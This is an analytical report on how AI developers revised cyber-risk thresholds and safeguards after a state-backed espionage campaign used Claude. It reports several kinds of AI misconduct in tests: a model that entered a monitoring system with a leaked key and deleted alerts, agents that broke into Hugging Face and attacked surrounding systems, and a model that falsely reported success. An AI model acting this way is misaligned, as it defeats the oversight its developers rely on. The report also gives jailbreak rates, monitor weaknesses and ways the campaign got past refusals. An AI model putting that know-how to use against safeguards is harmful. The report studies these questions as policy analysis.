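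In *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, OpenAI cites a review in which two European Union cybersecurity bodies used its models and others to look for flaws in 27 software projects. The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the potential flaws and confirmed 95 percent as genuine. A safeguard that blocks this kind of work may leave real vulnerabilities unfixed for longer.

Anthropic has answered complaints mainly with appeals, adjustments to its classifiers and wider verification. On its original help page, it warned that it would sometimes turn down eligible applicants and might still block approved users' legitimate work. It repeats the warning about blocks for all three new tiers. Reviews for Red Team Access should take two weeks, but demand has slowed them. Applicants who qualify for Defense Access can use it while they wait.

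Anthropic lets independent researchers apply only for Defense Access, however good their record, whereas OpenAI accepts approved individuals in both Daybreak tiers. Anthropic may also reject an organisation because of its customers. In an earlier version of *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), it said that it was more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement clients, because they might pass the capabilities on.

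In July, Anthropic listed reverse engineering of malware as a benign use that Fable 5's classifiers weren't intended to block. By October, it was warning that classifiers might interrupt malware analysis on its generally available models, and it offered Defense Access to affected professionals. Analysts who didn't need special access before might now have to prove their identity to do the same work without interruptions.

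Some researchers object that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, The Vanguard USA reports, citing TechCrunch. OpenAI has responded by widening access and making it cheaper. In September, it announced in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* that it was committing $1 billion to subsidised access, training and other support for people who defend essential services. This funding doesn't help researchers if the model still refuses their task at their access tier.

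The objection is strongest for work that open-weight models already do well. Anthropic considers it low-risk to find vulnerabilities that other models or tools can identify, yet it says Fable 5 still blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests as part of its safety margin. Blocking those requests slows defenders and hinders attackers very little. The case for blocking is much better for long, multi-stage intrusions like GTG-1002's, which need a more capable model.

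## What Anthropic put in writing about cyber risk

Anthropic had more reason than any other developer to change its safety framework after November 2025, because GTG-1002 had used Anthropic's model and Anthropic's staff had investigated the campaign. The policy then in force, version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, had no cyber threshold and promised only to look further into cyber operations. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy three months after the disclosure but did not add a cyber threshold. It did publish rules on hacking that winter, in a separate document written to comply with a California law.

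### The four thresholds of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, has four capability thresholds:

- Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons: a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage.
- New kinds of chemical and biological weapons: a model can significantly help, for example, a team with expert backing to produce weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did.
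- Sabotage by AI systems: an organisation relies so heavily on AI systems, and gives them such wide access, that they could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- Automated research: AI systems can do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now, Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research.

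The sabotage threshold concerns what an AI system could do to an organisation that trusts it, most likely an AI company. It does not cover attacks like those by GTG-1002, a group of outsiders who used Claude against other people's networks.

In the rewrite, Anthropic also dropped version 2.2's promise to investigate cyber operations, so its voluntary policy contained less about hacking after the campaign than before.

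The policy could still cover cyber misuse indirectly. Anthropic recommends that once a model can automate research, its developer make a strong argument that the model won't make any user, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. A catastrophic cyberattack would presumably count. But state-backed hackers were using Claude long before any model could automate research. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the corresponding threshold in the old policy.

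The rewrite also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

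Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all of them have strong safety measures that it doesn't yet match. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to speed up research. A model that was exceptionally good at hacking but ordinary at research wouldn't trigger either promise.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic can change the contents at any time, so the policy rests mainly on trust. Anthropic kept some firm procedural duties, such as publishing regular risk reports, but his description fits the parts on dangerous capabilities. Even if Anthropic had added a cyber threshold in February, it would have constrained the company less than one in version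 2.2 would have.

### Four more revisions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four more times over the next five months. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the reasons for each update, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a similar list of changes.

| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the threshold for automated research, and said that Anthropic may pause development even when the policy doesn't require it |
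| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, more say over external reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated research again, and changed the rules for reports on risk |

None of these changes concerned cyberattacks by users, and version 3.4 has the same four thresholds under slightly different names. Although no threshold in this policy required either step, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April and, by October, was blocking most cyber work on its generally available models.

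Anthropic therefore didn't need a written cyber threshold to impose burdensome restrictions. The drawback is that it can also loosen them without breaking the policy.

The policy may have helped with cyber safeguards indirectly. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain classifiers and to exempt trusted users from them, and in 2026 it used the same combination against hacking. Anthropic (2026) says the old policy pushed it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers for weapons-related content. That experience probably made the cyber classifiers easier to build, though Anthropic doesn't say so.

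### Why the campaign didn't count as catastrophic

The policy covers catastrophic risks, and Anthropic gives "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. GTG-1002 broke into a handful of organisations and stole information from some of them. That may have been very serious for the victims, but it fell far short of this standard. Even if the group had broken into all of its roughly 30 targets, it would have been hard to call that a destabilisation of global systems.

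That explains why the campaign itself didn't activate anything in the policy, but not why Anthropic left out cyber altogether, since a capability threshold is supposed to apply before a catastrophe. Anthropic activated stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 as a precaution, without waiting for somebody to use Claude in an attack. A model that can run most of an espionage campaign might also help a more destructive group attack hospitals or a power grid.

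To justify leaving out cyber, Anthropic would need to argue that even a model much better at hacking couldn't lead to a catastrophe of this size, or that defenders would gain enough from the same model to offset the danger. Anthropic suggested the second argument in version 2.2, but in 2026 it gave no specific reason for the omission in either the post explaining the rewrite or the policy's list of changes.

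In that post, Anthropic gave three general reasons for changing the policy. The first was that capability thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such a study finished.

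The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and prioritised competitiveness and economic growth, though Anthropic had hoped they would act as models crossed important thresholds. The third was that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which says that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model is "currently not possible".

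These reasons help explain the weaker promises, but not the absence of cyber risk. Ambiguous tests are, if anything, less of a problem for hacking than for biology, because a tester can safely let a model attack a prepared network and see whether it gets in, whereas nobody can test a biological weapon by releasing it. Testers would still struggle to estimate the harm to society from a successful test break-in, since that depends on how well real organisations defend themselves.

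More likely, Anthropic had already dealt with cyber risk elsewhere. It wrote in version 3.0 that it wanted to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that it would address legal requirements in separate documents. By February 2026, it had such a document, which covered hacking.

### Goals and risk reports under the policy

Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with progress updates. Anthropic says these are public goals rather than hard commitments. One goal that looks relevant to GTG-1002, set in February 2026, is to develop a better way for Anthropic to find jailbreaks itself, partly to stay ahead of state-sponsored groups with large teams trying to get around its safeguards.

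The target Anthropic set, however, covered only classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the target on 6 October, nearly three months early. It had built an automated system and compared that system with the outside researchers it paid to find weaknesses in its biological weapons classifiers. The comparison doesn't show how well the system would find ways around the cyber classifiers, which an attacker may be able to get past with only a plausible story about authorised testing.

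By April, Anthropic had met another relevant goal by completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Longer retention would help it catch campaigns like GTG-1002's, but Anthropic didn't tie the goal to hacking, and better records would also help against other kinds of misuse.

The policy also requires a Risk Report every three to six months. In each one, Anthropic must assess at least the dangers behind its four thresholds, so it doesn't have to assess cyberattacks by users. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the policy changes since the previous report. They concern automated research, biological and chemical weapons, and the reports themselves.

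In August, Anthropic raised one risk level from "very low" to "low" after three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). SC Media describes the category as AI models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions. Its category labels don't match the report's contents list, but this description fits the chapter on misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. The change was therefore a response to the behaviour of Anthropic's own models, not to spies or criminals misusing them.

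### The Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. It covers cyber offence, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Anthropic says in its announcement that the framework sorts model capabilities into tiers for these risks and explains the company's approach to safeguards. The announcement does not define the tiers or give the measures for each, leaving both to the framework.

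Anthropic published the framework five weeks after disclosing the espionage campaign, but gave a California law as the reason. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires large AI developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. California's governor signed it on 29 September 2025, six weeks before the disclosure, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic would therefore have had to publish a framework by January even if the campaign had never happened.

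The campaign could still have influenced what Anthropic wrote about cyber risk. But Anthropic doesn't mention the campaign in its announcement, and says much of the framework reflects practices it had followed for years.

### How the California law makes a framework binding

SB 53 leaves the choice of safeguards largely to the company. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework, so the state can enforce the company's own commitments. If Anthropic wrote that it would give models at a certain cyber tier only to verified users and then released one to everyone, California's attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework.

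Anthropic can still change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of making a material change. In its announcement, Anthropic said that the law would keep companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly". That is accurate, but a company can still abandon a commitment openly if it explains why.

The same arrangement gives a cautious company a reason to promise less in writing. The state can check whether a developer kept a precise promise, but a vague one is much harder to enforce. A company that wants to avoid penalties may therefore promise only what it is sure it can do and leave its more ambitious plans in a voluntary document. Anthropic separated its two documents roughly this way, describing the compliance framework as the document for SB 53 and other regulations, and the Responsible Scaling Policy as its view of best practice, which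 might go further than the law or differ from it.

The compliance framework covers cyber misuse, but the policy described as more ambitious has no threshold for it.

SB 53 sets a much lower bar for catastrophic risk than Anthropic does. An incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision.

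GTG-1002's campaign probably meets neither part of that test. Nobody has published an estimate of the victims' losses, but $1 billion would be a lot for a handful of intrusions. People also made the main decisions. The database example is debatable because nobody reviewed Claude's work until it had downloaded the data, but the operators still made the final selection.

Because of the oversight condition, the law's cyber provision might not cover an attack in which a person meaningfully supervised each major step, even if it covered one that did the same damage with the same model but without that supervision. Yet the supervised attack could well be more dangerous, because a skilled operator can correct the model's mistakes.

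Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised the framework on other grounds. Mowshowitz's post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists Calvin's complaints, including that Anthropic was the first company to create a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy. Calvin also objected that the framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment, the company's own use of its models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to the wider list with examples of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including supporting SB 53 and delaying Mythos.

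Calvin's point about internal deployment matters little for a campaign like GTG-1002's, because the group used a product Anthropic had already released. It matters more for the cyberattacks that Anthropic's models carried out during tests, because a model can break into an outside organisation before Anthropic has released it to anyone.

### The European Code of Practice

Anthropic also uses its compliance framework to address European rules. Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories commit to adopting a framework for severe risks, assessing and reducing those risks throughout a model's life, and reporting serious incidents. Cyber offence is one of four risks they must always consider.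 The others are loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

The Code's description of cyber offence, as METR reproduces it, fits GTG-1002 better than the definitions in SB 53 and Anthropic's policy. It covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks and includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious users or increasing the impact they can achieve. Anthropic estimated that Claude let one operator do the work of a ten-person team, which is arguably an example. The description sets no minimum number of deaths and makes no exception for attacks that people supervise.

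### What a cyber tier can look like

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample policy for companies that need to comply with such rules. It uses "we" throughout, as a real company's policy would, but the developer it describes is hypothetical. METR last updated this version on 13 August 2025, a month before Anthropic detected GTG-1002.

Its sample cyber tier covers a model that can carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself at no greater cost than hiring human experts. METR turns this into a test result: the model must solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the imaginary company must have security good enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing the model's weights. Before releasing it to outside users, it must do three things:

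- verify the identity of users who want advanced hacking capabilities, perhaps by sending everyone else's requests to a weaker model
- monitor for criminal use, ban offenders and possibly alert the police
- make its best effort to train the model to refuse harmful requests, and filter what goes in and comes out.

Anthropic and OpenAI both took measures like these in 2026, including identity checks and sending risky requests to older models. These ideas were in METR's draft before anyone outside Anthropic knew about the espionage campaign, so the campaign can't have been their only source. The draft isn't evidence that either company got the ideas from METR.

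Whether a model reaches a tier like this depends on whether it passes METR's eight-hour test, not on whether anyone has used it in a real attack. Real attacks matter earlier, when a company decides which risks to examine, because METR lists incident data among the things companies should consult. METR also suggested that developers add tiers for uplift to human hackers. GTG-1002 would have been more relevant to such a tier, since its operators kept making decisions throughout.

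METR cautioned that its sample safeguards might not be enough, and that the Code doesn't prescribe these particular tiers. Companies can write looser or stricter ones, so Anthropic's announcement that it uses tiers for cyber offence is little evidence of how strict they are.

METR revised its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) on 18 November, five days after Anthropic's disclosure, evidently because of California's new law, SB 53. METR added the law as a source and marked which passages derived from it and which from the European Code, but left the description of cyber offence unchanged. It also became blunter about the text's limits, saying that it did not consider the example state of the art or believe that it would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

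### Anthropic's proposal for a law covering cyber risk

Anthropic's position on what the law should cover has changed more clearly than its voluntary policy. In 2025 it proposed that Congress require developers to publish frameworks for serious risks. Its examples were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms and harms from AI systems acting on their own, but not hacking by users. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* named four catastrophic risks that the law should address: cyber risk, biological risk, loss of control and automated research.

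Anthropic argued for the change mainly with evidence of what its models could do. It wrote that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, and that such abilities made it more important to protect hospitals and the energy grid. Its summary of the proposal doesn't mention the espionage campaign. A month later, version 3.4 of Anthropic's own policy still didn't include cyber among its thresholds, and Anthropic hasn't explained why it left out a risk that it wants the law to treat as catastrophic.

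Under the proposal, the government could block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Developers would have to test their models, publish summaries of the results and pay for at least one qualified independent evaluator to review their work. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide annual revenue and rise with repeated violations, so they could be far larger than California's $1 million. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations by companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research and development spending.

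Anthropic also recommended public measures against hacking that don't depend on AI companies' promises. The government would help secure widely used software, replace outdated systems in critical infrastructure, and give its operators technical support. A dedicated office would track the hacking abilities of the most advanced models. These measures would also help against attackers who use open-weight models.

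In a post on 30 November 2026, Amodei went further and called for regulators to be able to block a model's training and internal use as well as its release, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Under his proposal, companies would have to assess a new model's security, monitoring and alignment before training it. If Congress passed such a law, it would address the gap in internal deployment that Calvin had identified.

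Anthropic's lobbying could affect existing rules. In June it said Congress shouldn't override state AI laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as its proposal. Anthropic later shared a draft bill with Congress. The draft leaked, and critics say it didn't meet that condition. Calvin objected that the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no bill. If a federal law displaced SB 53 without an equivalent duty to comply with a published framework, Anthropic's cyber tiers would become voluntary again.

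## How OpenAI and Google applied their existing cyber thresholds

OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had cyber thresholds in November 2025, so they could tighten their practice without rewriting the thresholds, by deciding sooner that a model had reached one. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026 and named one Critical in September, both times using definitions it had published in April 2025.

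### OpenAI's warning of December 2025

In a post on 10 December 2025, OpenAI warned that new models might reach its High cyber threshold. It based the warning on the rise in capture-the-flag scores from 27 percent for GPT-5 to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

GPT-5 is a general-purpose model, whereas GPT-5.1-Codex-Max specialises in coding. In its system card (the safety report published with a model), OpenAI called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max its first model trained to keep working on one task over millions of tokens, the chunks of text a model processes. Part of the rise may therefore come from specialisation. But attackers can also choose the specialised model, so the comparison is still relevant to what they could get from OpenAI.

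OpenAI did not mention GTG-1002, and wrote only that its protections change with the threat landscape and that any developer's most advanced models may be open to cyber misuse. Fouad Matin of OpenAI was more specific, saying in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* that the "forcing function" for the warning was the models' ability to work for extended periods.

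Axios recalled that OpenAI had issued a similar warning about biological weapons in June 2025, a month before it released ChatGPT Agent, which it rated High in that category. OpenAI had also predicted in its November system card that its models would soon cross the High cyber threshold. The December post looks like OpenAI's usual response to rising test scores. The espionage campaign may have added some urgency, but the post makes sense without it.

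Matin said that attacks relying on these long runs would be caught "pretty easily" in any defended environment. That falls short of High as OpenAI described it in the post, which was partly about breaking into well-defended systems. The description also differs from the one in the framework:

| Source | Finding and exploiting flaws | Carrying out intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Automates the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets |
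| Post of December 2025 | Develops working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems | Meaningfully assists complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites |

The December wording is stricter about exploits because it specifies zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. It is looser about intrusions, since a model only has to assist with them. That looser condition would have addressed the complaint in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that models might greatly strengthen human hackers before automating anything. But OpenAI went back to the framework's wording two months later, when it first treated a model as High.

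### The first High rating

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that this was the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, according to Fortune. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI claimed only that it couldn't rule High out.

OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It chose a test for each skill and set a "canary" score for each test. A model must reach all three scores to be High, but reaching them does not prove that it is.

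Real incidents therefore affected how OpenAI applied its threshold. But OpenAI didn't name them, and because it was looking for severe harm, it might not have counted a campaign like GTG-1002's.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach all three scores. On capture-the-flag challenges, the main evidence in the December post, it did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had rated below High. On CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications that OpenAI used to measure consistency, the score rose from 87 to 90 percent. OpenAI ran 34 challenges, so the gain amounts to about one challenge. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, so this small gain may have helped the new model reach High.

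The clear improvement was on the Cyber Range, where a model must plan and carry out a whole attack on an emulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of the 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. In one, it had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy of the program, work out its weakness and exploit that to break in. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed.

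In another scenario, the model's attack set off alerts that stopped the model from finishing. The model found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left in a log, used it to enter the monitoring system, and deleted the alerts. OpenAI fixed the mistake, and the model then failed the scenario.

The Cyber Range results are less impressive than they look. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds once in 16 attempts, so a model with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt would pass about 81 percent of the time. The emulated networks also have less clutter than real ones and no defenders to detect and respond to the attack.

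Outside testers reported mixed results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used GPT-5.3-Codex to find previously unknown bugs, and the model was still producing new findings after tens of hours. In tests by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, it succeeded in 86 percent of attempts at simulated network attacks, 72 percent at finding and exploiting flaws, and 53 percent at evading defences. The general-purpose GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had not treated as High, scored 100, 80 and 53 percent respectively. Irregular ran the two models through different software, so the comparison is rough.

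GPT-5.3-Codex also failed every challenge in Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls the High rating "a conservative deployment posture". That seems right, because OpenAI accepted the burdens of a High rating on uncertain evidence when it could have cited Irregular's results and waited for a stronger model.

### How robust the High safeguards were

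In the framework, OpenAI promises robust safeguards before it releases a High model, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough. The release of GPT-5.3-Codex showed how much OpenAI considered enough in practice.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and tracked each account's risky behaviour. Frequent users of the riskier capabilities had to verify their identity through its trusted-access programme. A fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity and passed them to a second model, which decided whether a response was safe to show. On a deliberately difficult test, the second model flagged 88.8 percent of the unsafe responses, but only 24.1 percent of the responses it flagged were unsafe.

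OpenAI also paid people to attack this monitor. In 1,375 hours of work, they found six universal jailbreaks, each of which worked on all six sample requests. The UK's AI Security Institute developed a single-message jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, this jailbreak succeeded on 77.8 percent of a set of forbidden cyber requests.

OpenAI released the model anyway. It argued that jailbreaks would be hard to find, that its monitoring could still catch people who used them, and that it could fix any that became public. The first argument is weak because the institute found a jailbreak in ten hours, although its staff are much more skilled than most criminals. The second is stronger because 200 attempts at a forbidden request are easy to detect, at least if they all come from one account.

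Among the remaining dangers, OpenAI listed the splitting of a campaign into small, low-risk steps, a problem it called "under-studied". GTG-1002 had used that method against Claude. OpenAI also concluded that the most serious cyber risk is best assessed by looking at whole campaigns rather than single actions. It may have drawn on Anthropic's report for both points, but it didn't cite the report, and any experienced security team could have thought of them.

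### Astra and the Critical rating

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released before Astra, reached only the High cyber threshold. OpenAI reported that it could find flaws and build parts of exploits but couldn't carry out a whole attack on a hardened target by itself.

Astra did much better. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company couldn't rule out a Critical rating for the model. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of test results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, less than seven months after the company first treated a model as High.

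Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

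Security experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. For the browser, the model built an attack that ran commands on the user's computer when the browser opened a web file. For the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had for its first High rating, but it doesn't quite meet the definition of Critical. A Critical model can build zero-day exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". OpenAI described work on one browser, one operating system and V8. It also explained the rating by saying that Astra could work "without a person guiding each step", which is a weaker claim than the definition requires. Experts led some of the tests, and OpenAI didn't say how much they helped. OpenAI may have unpublished results from other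 systems, or it may have again chosen the rating out of caution.

In the framework, OpenAI promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, it paused only the internal activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. This arguably kept the promise, because OpenAI set out the new controls on the same day that it announced the possible Critical rating.

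Some of the delay occurred because OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after its own agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber test. Astra wasn't involved, but the incident affected its safeguards. OpenAI added monitoring that can stop a model when it appears to be exceeding its authority, and tested whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving an assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra in none.

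OpenAI also strengthened its defences against malicious users. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also widened the context its monitoring covers for users it considers high-risk, to catch more of this abuse. The wider context should help against an attacker who splits up a campaign, but less if the attacker uses many new accounts that each look harmless, as GTG-1002 did.

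OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September despite its Critical rating, which Axios had described in December as the level at which a model is unsafe to release publicly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. The rating led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards and initially limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

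In November, OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, its specialised model for vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI also said it was seeing more attempts at misuse by malicious hackers, but the rating measures what the model can do.

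### Whether OpenAI rewrote its thresholds

OpenAI kept its definitions of High and Critical almost word for word the same from April 2025 to September 2026, but it changed how it interpreted another part of the framework.

In the February system card, OpenAI said it had recently noticed that its framework could be read as requiring safeguards for any model rated High for cybersecurity, even when only OpenAI's staff used it. The company said it had meant to require safeguards for internal use only if the model could also work for long periods without direction. It admitted that it had no robust tests of that ability.

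That summer, the break-in at Hugging Face showed what a model could do before release. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring hadn't covered every training and testing run in which models used tools. A broader reading of the framework would have committed OpenAI in writing to protect against misbehaviour by High models in internal use, though it wouldn't necessarily have prevented the break-in.

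On 18 August, OpenAI said it would revise the framework because of the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Axios reported that the rewrite was already under way (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI said the new version would bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, so it will probably deal more with the behaviour of OpenAI's own models than with hackers who use them. The company doesn't appear to have published it yet.

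On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document containing its cyber thresholds, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how it meets the new Californian and European rules. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three cyber tiers. The second closely follows the existing definition of High, and the third repeats the existing definition of Critical. OpenAI designated the document as its framework under California's SB 53, which made the previously voluntary thresholds partly enforceable.

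### Whether GTG-1002's campaign met the definition of High

OpenAI never had to rate the Claude model that GTG-1002 used, but the campaign makes a good test of what High means.

The case for High is strongest under the December wording, which covers models that meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies. Claude's assistance to GTG-1002 was meaningful by any ordinary standard, because it worked on most stages of the intrusions and, by Logan Graham's estimate, let one operator do the work of ten people.

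The campaign also fits the general idea behind the framework, which concerns models that remove "bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Skilled labour is one such bottleneck, and Claude replaced much of it.

It is less certain that the campaign was stealthy. Anthropic detected it fairly quickly, but by monitoring the group's use of Claude, which the victims couldn't see. Anthropic published little about whether the victims had noticed the intrusions.

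One argument against a High rating is that Anthropic didn't report any zero-days in widely used software, and the group's methods were mostly familiar. It's also unclear whether the targets were well defended, because the group got into only a handful of them, which may have been the weakest.

People also made the main decisions, so Claude didn't automate the operation from start to finish. The framework's text could still cover such a case, since it gives automation as one way of removing bottlenecks and doesn't rule out others. But in February, OpenAI tested only for the forms of automation that the framework names.

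Claude's false reports of success are the biggest obstacle to rating it High under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough, so it would have been odd to rate Claude High when it invented results.

OpenAI's newer tiers are also evidence against a High classification. Its Frontier Governance Framework puts "material technical assistance to active cyber operations using known attack methodologies" in the lowest tier. The examples include coordinated campaigns that affect several organisations, which fairly describes what GTG-1002 did.

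The campaign probably meets the December definition, but not the framework's definition as OpenAI applied it in February. If so, some of OpenAI's models from late 2025 might also have met the December definition, even though the company rated them below High.

A real campaign is also an imperfect test of what a model can do. GTG-1002 had to work around Claude's refusals and may not have used its full capabilities, but the operators' skill also contributed to the results. A developer can test its model without refusals and against known defences, so it could reasonably treat a campaign like this as a reason to run more tests, not as proof that a model has crossed a threshold.

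### Google's cyber threshold

Google DeepMind had changed its threshold before either of the November reports. Under version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, a model meets the threshold if it helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", as METR quotes it. The earlier test was a tenfold cut in cost compared with the AI tools of 2024.

GTG-1002 would have come closer to meeting the threshold under the old wording. A group that does ten people's work with one operator has cut its labour costs by roughly a factor of ten. But labour isn't the only cost, and Graham was comparing the group with a team of people, not with hackers who had 2024's AI tools. Under version 3.0, whether the case meets the threshold depends mostly on the amount of harm, and a handful of thefts probably isn't severe enough.

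Experimental malware such as PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE is even further from meeting the threshold. Google's threat intelligence therefore gave it good reason to improve Gemini's classifiers, but little to conclude that Gemini had reached a threshold defined by severe harm.

Those findings couldn't show whether a Gemini model had reached the threshold, because attackers may use a model badly or use an old one, as PROMPTFLUX's author did at first. Google would need to test its latest Gemini model directly. METR's comparison covers the companies' policies but not their ratings of particular models, so it can't show whether Google has since decided that a Gemini model reached the threshold. Google DeepMind has also issued version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which may define the threshold differently.

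### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

METR's comparison dates from December 2025, only a few weeks after the two reports. That is too early to show whether other developers revised their policies in response, but it does show how they defined serious cyber risk at the time:

| Developer | Main cyber terms in December 2025 | How GTG-1002's campaign compares |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Fully automated break-in to a fully patched corporate network, cheaply or quickly; also automated zero-day attacks and large-scale scams | People made key decisions, and the targets' defences are unknown |
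| Microsoft | High: helps people with low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks | The operators were skilled, and they stole data |
| Amazon | Helps a moderately skilled person find new, high-value flaws and automate their exploitation | The group relied mostly on known methods |
| xAI | No cyber threshold; relied on outside tests that put its models below a human professional | Claude was unreliable but did most of the hands-on work |

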